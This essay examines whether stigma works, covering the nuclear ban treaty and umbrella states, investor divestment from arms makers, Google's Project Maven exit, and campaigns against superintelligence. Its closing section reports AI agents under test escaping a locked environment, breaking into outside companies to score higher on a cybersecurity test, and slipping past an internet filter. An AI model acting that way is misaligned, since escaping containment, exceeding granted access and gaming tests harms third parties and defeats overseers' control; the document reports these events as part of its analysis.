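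Finnemore and Sikkink also expect the adopters to include critical states, and the treaty has not met this condition. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither has any member of NATO. The Philippines and Thailand are parties despite their defense ties with the United States, so the obstacle for allies is relying on another state's nuclear weapons, rather than the alliance itself.

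### The first Review Conference

South Africa presided over the treaty's first review conference, which ran from 30 November to 4 December. The Japanese campaigner 川崎 (2026) explains in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* that its main task was to assess a plan of 50 actions the parties had adopted in Vienna in 2022. The plan covers recruiting new members, helping victims, cleaning up test sites and working out how to verify disarmament. A report prepared for the meeting recommended a trust fund for people and places harmed by nuclear use and testing. Contributions would be voluntary, and a committee would still have to negotiate the fund's rules for a later meeting to adopt. On the last day, delegates were due to adopt a final document to serve as an action plan for the next five years.

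Agreement on such a document would be weak evidence of stigma, because every government with a vote has already renounced nuclear weapons. Agreement is harder to reach in the NPT, whose members include the five recognized nuclear powers. Its review conference failed in May 2026, the third in a row to fail, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

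According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, a late version of the unsuccessful NPT draft still mentioned the ban treaty. But negotiators had removed or weakened criticism of expanding arsenals, a reference to no first use, and the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. Of these, the last comes closest to stigmatizing possession. According to IPS, governments seldom acknowledged the ban treaty in the debates. The nuclear-armed states seem more willing to accept a mention of the treaty than direct criticism of their own weapons.

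### Umbrella states as observers

States outside the treaty may attend its meetings as observers. They can speak and submit papers but not vote, and attending does not oblige them to join. Four NATO members (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway) observed the first meeting in June 2022. The Netherlands did not attend the second in 2023, and none of the four attended the third in 2025.

Norway, which hosted the first humanitarian conference in 2013, sent nobody to the opening of the Review Conference, according to campaigners quoted in Teige's *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (2026). In October its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had defended being present where governments discuss disarmament. He said Norway had stayed away in 2025 because the threats had grown and NATO had to stay united. Germany also declined to attend. Its foreign ministry said that the treaty contradicts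 German security interests and that Russia's war showed that nuclear deterrence is indispensable, according to Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland nimmt nicht an Atomwaffenverbotskonferenz teil*.

Russia's invasion can't be the whole explanation, because Germany and Norway sent observers to the first meeting four months after it began. NATO governments now seem more worried about appearing divided, particularly as they have become less sure of American protection.

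Japan has never observed a ban treaty meeting. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said that observing would send the wrong message and might undermine the country's security, according to elbalad.news' *اليابان*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi may review the third of Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles, which keeps nuclear weapons out of the country. She intends to keep the bans on making and possessing them, according to UA.News' *Japan declines observer role at UN nuclear conference*.

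Supporters of the ban could read these absences as avoidance, and so as a sign that the stigma is working. Motegi's remark does imply that attending sends a message. But he was probably thinking of how Japan's ally and Japan's nuclear-armed neighbors would interpret it, not the treaty's members. Within the alliances, attending the meeting has itself become slightly disreputable.

Australia is the exception. It has observed every meeting since 2022, and in 2026 it sent the deputy speaker of its lower house, its most senior representative so far. 川崎 (2026) recounts in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加* that Anthony Albanese persuaded the Labor Party in 2018 to promise to sign and ratify the treaty once in government. He has been prime minister since 2022 and has done neither, though his government abstains on the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty instead of voting against it. If the treaty puts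 pressure on any umbrella state, it is Australia, and so far that pressure has changed its UN vote and the seniority of the observers it sends.

### Arsenals and doctrine since 2017

The world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and 12,241 in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The treaty had little to do with the fall, which came mostly from the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, were slightly larger in 2025 than in 2023 by SIPRI's count, and its estimate of China's warheads rose from 270 to 600 between 2017 and 2025.

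The democracies where campaigners had the most access moved the same way. By early 2020 the United States had put a new low-yield warhead on its submarines. In 2021 Britain abandoned a plan to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads and raised the ceiling to 260. President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads, reversing a long decline. In 2008 President Sarkozy had presented a total below 300 as evidence of French restraint, so the French government had changed its mind about what would reflect well on it.

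Doctrine has changed in the same direction. Russia announced in 2023 that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in 2024 it lowered its stated threshold for using them. New START has ended, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, apart from gaps between earlier agreements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said at the Review Conference that nuclear weapons were increasingly prominent in security doctrines and political rhetoric, as quoted in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

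The treaty may still have restrained some governments, because arsenals might have grown faster without it. Sauer and Reveraert also warned that rejection and counter-stigmatization could make governments more attached to their weapons, but there is no good evidence that this happened. China, Russia and France ignored the treaty and had other reasons to expand their arsenals or make nuclear threats. The simplest reading is that the treaty had little effect on the nuclear-armed states in either direction.

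### What publics think about joining

Public opinion is more favorable. In a survey experiment published in 2020 by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, about 75 percent of respondents favored Japan joining the ban treaty and about 18 percent were against it. Support was not significantly lower among respondents who first read arguments of the kind the Japanese government makes, or who learned that others opposed joining.

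The same researchers found majority support in the United States too, but it was less secure. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2022) found that official objections and information about other people's opinions could each turn Americans against the treaty. The countries may differ because Japanese respondents already knew their government's case and had settled views, while most Americans were hearing of the treaty for the first time. If so, American support was a first reaction, which an administration could probably reverse if the treaty became an important issue.

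A 2021 study by Michal Onderco, Michal Smetana and two colleagues found that Dutch people were much keener to join the ban treaty alongside NATO allies or the nuclear-armed states than alone. Someone who thought it shameful to host nuclear weapons would want to stop whether or not others did. The Dutch answers look more like a preference for mutual disarmament, which Dutch governments also say they favor, than like stigma.

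The Netherlands also shows how far public pressure can get. The peace organization PAX collected 40,000 signatures, enough to put a subject before the Dutch parliament. The debate in April 2016 lasted more than four hours and produced motions in favor of a ban. The Dutch government took part in the treaty talks the following year but voted against the text. In 2024 F-35s replaced older Dutch aircraft as the planes assigned to carry American nuclear bombs.

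These surveys measure people's opinions but not how much they care about the issue. Three-quarters of Japanese respondents can favor the treaty while electing governments that refuse to join it, if they vote on prices and pensions. Campaigners can more plausibly claim to have won over the public in Japan than in the United States, but Japan's policy has not changed.

### Did the treaty change the language of 2022?

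Supporters' best evidence of the treaty's influence concerns the language governments use about nuclear threats. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the treaty's parties met in Vienna and condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit". ICAN argues that this helped shape the wording of later condemnations by leaders outside the treaty, including the G20's statement that November, which called nuclear use and threats "inadmissible".

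The ban treaty could plausibly have had that influence through G20 members that had signed it. Indonesia, which chaired the G20 that year and managed the drafting, was a signatory, as was Brazil. South Africa and Mexico were parties. Like the treaty, the G20's sentence condemns threats as well as use.

But the sentence has other possible explanations. UN resolutions had condemned nuclear use since 1961, and the Non-Aligned Movement had long wanted protection against nuclear threats as well as use. Western governments wanted the strongest criticism of Russia that Russia would not block, and China and India wanted to discourage escalation. To establish the treaty's influence, we would need drafting records or participants' accounts of where the sentence came from. That influence seems a reasonable explanation for Indonesia's part in the drafting, but a much less reasonable one for why the United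 States, Britain and France accepted the sentence.

The three Western powers evidently did not think they had condemned their own policies. All three still rely on threatening nuclear retaliation, which a literal reading of "inadmissible" would rule out. The sentence stigmatized Russia's threats, and other governments could endorse it without accepting any stigma on deterrence.

### Does stigma press only on open societies?

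If stigma works through voters, newspapers and shareholders, it will work mainly on countries where these are free. Nobody can organize a comparable campaign in Russia or China, and Williams therefore worries that a successful campaign would disarm only democracies. Brad Roberts, a former American defense official, warned that allies joining the treaty would significantly damage the protection the United States extends to them. Sauer and Reveraert themselves expect the debate to be livelier in democracies, and in 2018 they thought Britain was the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure to disarm.

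Europe provides some support for the objection. In Germany and the Netherlands, campaigners turned the hosting of American bombs into a parliamentary issue. In Belarus, the government used a referendum in February 2022 to remove the constitution's commitment to being nuclear-free, days after Russian troops had invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory. It then accepted Russian nuclear weapons, and no organized opposition was able to stop it.

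One reply is that stigma also works between governments, and that authoritarian leaders care about status too. Putin had to consider Chinese and Indian opinion in 2022. South Africa under white minority rule was far from an open society, but its government disarmed in the hope of acceptance abroad. However, the ban treaty's members have far less influence over Moscow than China and India had, and little over Beijing. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, and its membership has not visibly affected either.

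A better reply is that the harm has not occurred. Britain was expected to be the most vulnerable, but it has since raised the limit on its nuclear stockpile. The forecast depended on Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, who had said he would never use nuclear weapons. But even in 2016, more Labour members of parliament had voted to renew Britain's nuclear submarines than against, and Labour won the 2024 election under Keir Starmer promising to keep them. The following year his government decided to buy aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. Democracies seem to have been able to resist this stigma when they felt threatened.

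That answers the fear of one-sided disarmament, but only because the strategy has been weak everywhere. If it became stronger, so would the objection. Campaigners could meet part of the objection by asking democracies for steps that don't depend on Russian or Chinese good faith, such as compensating people harmed by their nuclear tests. ICAN reported during the Review Conference that France's National Assembly had voted to expand support for survivors of French testing in Algeria and French Polynesia. France can do that without weakening its deterrent. The survivors' campaigns began long before the ban treaty, however.

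### What would change the assessment

The ban treaty is only nine years old, and the ban on possessing poison gas came decades after the ban on using it. Supporters can therefore always argue that stigma needs more time to work, so it helps to specify in advance which effects they should expect and by when.

Australia is the earliest good test. Its governing party, Labor, promised to join the treaty, it has no nuclear-armed neighbor, and it must hold an election by May 2028. Labor attached conditions to its promise, including attention to verification and to the NPT, so a delay would not strictly break it. But if a friendly government in a relatively safe umbrella state does not even sign by the election, a more exposed one seems unlikely to.

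The treaty's next review is due in 2032. The strategy would deserve much more credit if, by the end of that year, at least one state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons had joined and said the treaty was part of the reason. NATO governments returning as observers while Russia still seemed dangerous would also count in its favor, but their return after a peace settlement could simply reflect reduced fear. If no state that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons has joined by then and membership is still below about 90, we should conclude that the treaty has mostly recorded the views of states that had already renounced nuclear weapons. It would be worse for the stigma if a member withdrew to host or acquire nuclear weapons, as the departures from the Mine Ban Treaty were for the stigma on mines.

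Warhead numbers are a less useful test over six years, because the nuclear-armed states respond mainly to each other. A better early sign would be a change in how they justify expanding their arsenals. If France or Britain began to treat new warheads as something to apologize for, as France implicitly did when it boasted of having fewer than 300, that would suggest the stigma had spread to possessing nuclear weapons. Both governments currently describe a larger arsenal as a responsible reaction to Russia, and their allies mostly agree.

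## Can stigma change what companies do?

A company can get rid of a stigma more easily than a state can, because it can sell the part of the business that people object to. It also depends on more groups that can withdraw their support. Shareholders can sell their shares, employees can resign, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments can withhold contracts and permits. These groups have different reasons to act, so a campaign may succeed with one and fail with the others.

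### Arms makers in the press

*Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations* (Vergne, 2012) used data on the global arms industry from 1996 to 2007 to study why some arms makers attract more public criticism than others. Making weapons did not automatically bring disapproval. Companies that also did other kinds of business drew less attention to their weapons, so people both criticized and praised them less strongly. Vergne also found that the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed which of a company's activities people noticed. Managers can therefore reduce disapproval by changing their mix of products and customers while still making weapons.

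Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that an arms maker was more likely to sell arms assets after the media attacked it. Attacks on similar companies had the same effect, though a weaker one. This is good evidence that stigma influences companies, although a company with bad press may have other reasons to sell. But divestment here means selling a business to somebody else, and the factory usually stays open.

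*Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement* studied American nuclear power from 1970 to 2000. According to Bocconi University's summary of the results, the companies most active in the industry were the least likely to withdraw. They seem to have preferred bearing the stigma to changing what kind of company they were. If this pattern is general, stigma should work better on companies for which the condemned activity is a sideline than on those that exist to do it.

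### Investors and the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors. Suppose it earns $10 a share and the share costs $100, so investors get 10 percent. If enough of them boycott the company, the price might fall to $80, and new buyers would get 12.5 percent. The company would then need to earn more from a project to justify raising money for it. The boycott hurts the company only if many investors join and the company needs new money. A company that funds its plans from profits can mostly ignore the boycott, though managers who own shares will dislike it.

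The economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk looked for this effect in "sin" stocks, the shares of American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. They found in 2009 that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer of these shares than of comparable ones, and that the shares had returned roughly 3 percent a year more since the 1960s, both of which a boycott should produce. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later disputed this explanation. They found that the extra return disappeared once they allowed for these companies' high profits and cautious investment, which would earn good returns in any industry.

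Even if Hong and Kacperczyk are right, the higher return on shunned stocks gives investors a reason to break the boycott. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have calculated that ethical investors control too little money to affect companies' decisions by selling, and they recommend keeping the shares and voting them. Tobacco companies still sell cigarettes after being shunned for decades.

### Who finances nuclear weapons

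ICAN and PAX's project Don't Bank on the Bomb names the institutions that finance nuclear-weapon producers and those that refuse to. The project's *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) lists 109 institutions with a policy against such investments, up from 35 in 2014 and 77 in 2019. Only 55 of the 109 excluded every producer from all their business, down from 59 of 101 in the previous edition, according to World Beyond War's *Rejecting Risk*.

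The number of financiers of the nuclear weapons industry fell for several years, then rose again. Common Dreams (2021) reported a drop from 390 to 338, as 127 institutions left the list and 75 joined it. Muñoz noted in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* that the total had fallen by about a quarter since the ban treaty took effect in 2021. Muñoz and Snyder (2026) reported the later rise in *Investing in the Arms Race*.

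| Data up to | Producers covered | Institutions financing them | Shares and bonds held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 306 | $461 billion |
| 2023 | 24 | 287 | $477 billion |
| 2024 | 24 | 260 | $514 billion |
| 2025 | 25 | 301 | $709 billion |

Between 2022 and 2024, 46 institutions dropped off the list, yet the value of the holdings rose by $53 billion. Rising share prices may account for that, but the companies were evidently not short of investors. Ten institutions held two-thirds of the 2025 total. The largest were Vanguard and BlackRock, which sell many index funds, and these buy whatever is in the index. The stigma is strongest in countries that have joined the ban treaty, but there was little money to withdraw there. Muñoz and Snyder note that only three of the 301 institutions, all South African, are from such countries.

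The count is a blunt measure. It includes investors only if they hold at least 0.5 percent of a company's shares or bonds, so an investor that cuts its stake from 0.6 to 0.4 percent disappears from the list without renouncing the investment. A threshold of 0.1 percent would have produced a list of nearly 3,000, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?*. The set of companies also changes between editions.

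### Why European funds came back

European investors have loosened their exclusions since Russia invaded Ukraine. In May 2025 PFA, Denmark's largest pension fund, readmitted about ten companies it had barred for making nuclear-weapon components, including Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing. Its head of responsible investment, Rasmus Bessing, told the pensions magazine IPE that people increasingly understood the need to invest in defense "so we can take better care of our own security". PFA's defense investments then grew almost tenfold, according to European Pensions' *PFA boosts defence investments tenfold after exclusion policy revised*. It still excludes makers of cluster munitions.

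Another Danish fund, AkademikerPension, readmitted six European companies that June but kept 46 arms makers on its blacklist, some of them for work on nuclear weapons outside Europe, according to its *New course for investment in European arms manufacturers*. The fund had previously objected to nuclear weapons regardless of who owned them. In 2026 it blacklisted the American company Amentum and three Chinese companies for work on nuclear weapons outside Europe, IPE reported.

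Other investors make similar distinctions. The Swedish bank SEB accepts nuclear-weapon companies based in NATO countries. Allianz Global Investors allows its sustainable funds to invest in nuclear weapons work that falls within the NPT, according to Insurance Journal's *Allianz Global Investors Scraps Nuclear, Military Exclusions to Back Europe Rearmament* (2025). Considine's objection to the ban treaty applies here too, because an investor can cite the NPT to justify financing these companies.

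The funds give security as their main reason, and some say their members' opinions changed. An executive at KPA Pension in Sweden, which decided to allow defense investments from 2026, said he had seen opinions change among both institutions and individual savers. Money must also have mattered. According to IPE, PFA's defense holdings returned 371 percent over 34 months, against 38 percent for a broad world index. We can't easily separate the two motives, because the invasion raised both arms makers' share prices and their reputations. Some investors have kept or tightened their exclusions.

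Norway's state fund, worth about $2.1 trillion, matters more than any of these because its ethical exclusions have guided hundreds of other investors, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. The fund has barred makers of nuclear-weapon components for about twenty years. In May 2025 parliament's finance committee considered ending the ban but kept it. That November parliament voted 85 to 17 to suspend the fund's ethical guidelines while a commission reviewed them. A dispute over the fund's Israeli holdings had prompted the review, and the Labour Party wanted the fund to remain a "broad, global index fund", according to European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*.

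On 15 October 2026 the commission proposed allowing investment in some nuclear-weapon producers. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on the alliance's nuclear weapons while its fund cannot invest in the companies behind them, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). He has a point, but the inconsistency could also be a reason to question that reliance. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, were furious. ICAN (2026) had warned the commission that lifting the exclusion would send "a particularly harmful signal". Parliament is due to vote in June 2027. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* (2026) values the 14 companies that could return to the fund at about $1 trillion, so the fund's money would make little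 difference to them, though its approval might.

### Customers, insurers and suppliers

Customers can punish a company if they have a choice of sellers and know what else the company makes. Governments buy nearly all weapons, so campaigners have to find a company that also sells to the public. In 1986 the American group INFACT began a boycott of General Electric, which sold light bulbs and refrigerators and also made the neutron generators that help set off nuclear warheads. Some hospitals refused to buy its scanners. General Electric stopped running the neutron generator plant in 1992, and Martin Marietta, a defense company, took it over. General Electric also agreed that year to sell Martin Marietta its aerospace division. INFACT claimed victory, but General Electric denied that the boycott was the reason, and shrinking military budgets after the Cold War gave it a good commercial motive.

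Insurers usually withdraw because they cannot estimate a loss or could not pay it, which has little to do with shame. Losing insurance can still stop a project, unless the government provides cover instead. In the 1950s American insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident, and companies then built the reactors.

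A supplier's refusal matters most when nobody else sells the same thing. Few companies can make the most advanced computer chips, so AI companies are more vulnerable to a refusal than arms makers. But a chip supplier that refused would lose some of its best customers, so it would probably refuse only if the law required it or if it feared losing more business elsewhere.

### Political licence

Companies also depend on politicians' tolerance, which stigma endangers when politicians have more to gain from attacking a company than from protecting it. Lately, politicians have had more to gain from protecting arms makers. In December 2025, after years of lobbying by the industry, the European Commission listed the weapons that rule a company out of sustainable investment: antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Muñoz and Snyder note that the Commission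 expressly left out nuclear weapons, although twelve European financial institutions had asked it earlier that year to widen the definition of excluded weapons.

Most EU members have joined the treaties against the four listed weapons, but only Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the nuclear ban. A weapons treaty seems to affect a company's standing mainly where its own government has joined the treaty.

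### Google and Project Maven

Staff have the most leverage when their skills are scarce, they can find another job easily, and they share the critics' view of the work. All three were true of many Google engineers in 2018. In 2017 the Pentagon had started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. The next month more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned, and hundreds of academics supported the protest.

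Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. But on 1 June the head of its cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

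Giving up the contract cost Google little. Maven was worth perhaps $15 million, and Google's parent company had revenues of about $111 billion in 2017. Leaked emails suggested, however, that the work could grow to $250 million a year. Executives were also nervous before the protest began. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, had warned colleagues in an email that weaponized AI would be "red meat to the media". She feared damage to the company's image, which was partly idealistic.

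Microsoft's experience shows how much these conditions mattered. In February 2019 some of its employees protested against a contract, worth up to $480 million, to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies, and it kept the contract. The contract was much larger than Maven, and Microsoft had long sold to the armed forces without embarrassment.

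Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Almost at once, critics attacked the company's refusal as shameful. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military while the company was turning down the Pentagon. This counter-stigmatization put Google's political licence at risk. Google had also stopped bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because the work might conflict with its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. By December 2022 it had accepted a share of a $9 billion successor contract.

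Google's staff had meanwhile lost much of the leverage they had in 2018. Google's parent company cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That May, nearly 200 employees of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, with no visible result. Competitors were also relaxing their rules. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

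On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". The war in Ukraine and the rivalry with China had made that argument much more respectable. Google had also made the promise alone, and no law, contract or agreement with rivals prevented the company from withdrawing it.

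Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company that takes pride in military work, took over much of it. In 2024 American officers said they had used Maven to help find targets in the Middle East. That May the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Some investors object to Palantir. By April 2026 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, had sold its holding, which had been worth €825 million six months earlier, according to NL Times' *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026). The complaint was about Palantir's work for American immigration authorities and the Israeli army.

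### When a shamed company leaves

The Maven protest changed Google but had little apparent effect on the Pentagon's use of AI, which illustrates the replacement problem. If a company that makes a fifth of some product stops, and its rivals replace three-quarters of what it made, total output falls by 5 percent, not 20. In weapons work the replacement is often complete, because the government still wants the product and will pay somebody to make it. Martin Marietta replaced General Electric. In 2024 Jacobs Solutions spun off a business that helps run the Nevada nuclear test site, and Amentum took it over. Jacobs may have had purely commercial reasons, but critics have to start again with the new owner, as AkademikerPension's blacklist shows.

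Replacement can also leave an activity to people who mind the stigma less. Google's employees objected to Maven and their managers were embarrassed by it, whereas Palantir attracts people who want to do such work. But a departure may cause delay, raise the cost, or persuade others that the work is disreputable. Google's exit probably had some of these effects for a few years, since its pledge gave employees elsewhere a standard to cite to their own managers.

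Replacement is harder when few companies can do the work. Only a handful can build the most advanced AI, so losing one would matter more than losing one contractor among dozens. Its departure might also ease the pressure on the others to hurry. But its researchers could join its rivals, and its customers and investors would look to those rivals too. If the danger is anyone building superintelligence, one company's withdrawal can at most delay it. To prevent it, stigma would have to reach all the capable companies at about the same time, or something they all need, such as chips or a government's permission.

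## What have campaigns against building superintelligence achieved?

Campaigners against superintelligence want people to condemn a technology before it exists, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria did. This is difficult because some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. In 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused some of their work, and their chief executives said that AI development ought to slow down. Campaigners had been asking for something like this since 2023, but other events that summer may better explain the pauses and the chief executives' statements.

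### The case for shaming the industry

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made the most ambitious argument for stigma in a 2023 essay. He predicted a moral backlash that could slow AI more than regulation would, and expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violent misuse to set it off. He thought researchers would leave the industry, because they are used to admiration and could earn good money elsewhere in computing. Investors would avoid AI as some of them avoid tobacco, and suppliers, including landlords and accountants, would turn AI companies away. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against something voters thought was evil, and the police would be more willing to enforce them.

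Google's engineers had this kind of power over Project Maven in 2018, so the claim about researchers is plausible. The claim about investors is weaker, since makers of tobacco and nuclear weapons still raise money without much trouble. Miller's historical examples, such as the campaigns against slavery and chemical weapons, are nearly all successes, so they don't show how often stigma fails. He also expected the danger to come mainly from people misusing AI, and less from engineers overlooking a dangerous fault. But the alarm of 2026 began when AI systems broke into other companies during tests run by the systems' own developers.

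In 2025 Miller went further, arguing that people who think AI may cause human extinction should call those who work in the industry evil, shun them, and welcome back anyone who quits and blows the whistle. Otherwise, he argued, the public will conclude that campaigners don't believe their own warnings. That is a fair worry, but campaigners can show they are serious without attacking every employee. ICAN tried to make pariahs of governments, not of the technicians who look after the warheads.

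Others in the same online discussion replied that blame should fall on the leaders. One cited the suffragette Constance Lytton, who blamed those in charge and described many of the policemen and prison guards she met as good people. Discrediting AI scientists would also hurt a campaign against AI, because the public looks to them to learn whether the danger is real. The same critic warned that when a small movement calls other people evil, onlookers may decide that the movement is the worse side. Miller answered that most people already worry about AI and only need to find out that they are the majority.

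One of the people he wanted to shame, an OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), also replied. The researcher said he did the job because he took the risk very seriously, and that comparisons with Nazi crimes, which others in the discussion had made, did not make him want to talk to critics. This is only one person's answer, but it suggests a limit to Goffman's condition that stigma works on people who share their critics' beliefs. The researcher shared the fear but thought his work was a response to it, so he did not feel disgraced.

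A campaign can try to stigmatize the goal of building superintelligence, the companies pursuing it, or their employees. Most organized campaigns have targeted the goal, which allows a company to restore its reputation by changing its plans. Unfortunately, a company can also keep its plans and stop calling the goal superintelligence, since there is no agreed test for whether a system is superintelligent.

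### What the campaigns ask for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but none of the leading laboratories did.

FLI released its next big statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It went further than the last, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith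 Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 70,000 people have signed.

The signatories meant different things by the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thought there was "simply no need" for superintelligence. The wording that let both men sign leaves it unclear whether building superintelligence is wrong or merely premature, whereas Fihn's treaty outlawed nuclear weapons without conditions.

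The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, concerns particular dangers instead of general capability. More than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and on ways to enforce the limits. They suggested banning, for example, giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without permission. These limits are more specific than a ban on superintelligence, which Legro would count in their favor, but a company could respect all of them and keep building more capable systems.

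Protest groups address the companies more directly. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations in support of a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general systems. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 one of its members, Guido Reichstadter, held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. Two other men began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked the company to promise to stop releasing more powerful models if its competitors did the same, but the company did not make the promise.

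The most successful appeal came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 AI company employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, only for tools to use if one ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

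Google's Maven protesters had accused their own employer, whereas the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the government and said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A letter that employers help to write does little to shame them, but this one did make the danger respectable to talk about, which outside campaigners had found much harder to do.

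### What the polls asked

FLI released a poll with its 2025 statement, for which the survey firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. According to Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the questionnaire defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Thirty percent thought such AI should never be developed, and 34 percent wanted it developed only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports. Another 16 percent gave answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous, and 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

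FLI's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That figure counts everyone except the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes people who were unsure and about 11 percent who would leave the matter to ordinary business. The 64 percent figure is impressive on its own.

The description was fairly balanced, since it mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks. But respondents also read that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks, and they apparently rated risks such as human extinction before giving their overall position. Thinking about extinction first may have made them more cautious. Rethink Priorities, a research group, found slightly lower support than other pollsters in an earlier survey about AI, and suggested that its more neutral wording might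 be the reason. In the same survey, 72 percent of American adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. That has probably changed, but University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) still found mixed views about AI's implications in a survey published this July.

None of these questions measures stigma, because people can want a technology delayed without thinking less of those who work on it. The closest evidence is an April 2025 Pew survey, cited in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), in which 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in AI companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The public is much less suspicious of researchers, at least outside the companies, and university researchers are among the people it would trust most about AI safety.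 Miller may be right that opponents of superhuman AI don't realize they are the majority, but many of them also expect it to be built. In the institute's own poll, 67 percent of respondents thought someone would develop it anyway.

### Why the companies slowed down in 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release. At the end of August Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organizations during tests, said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.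 In September an OpenAI agent got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet, and the company said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools.

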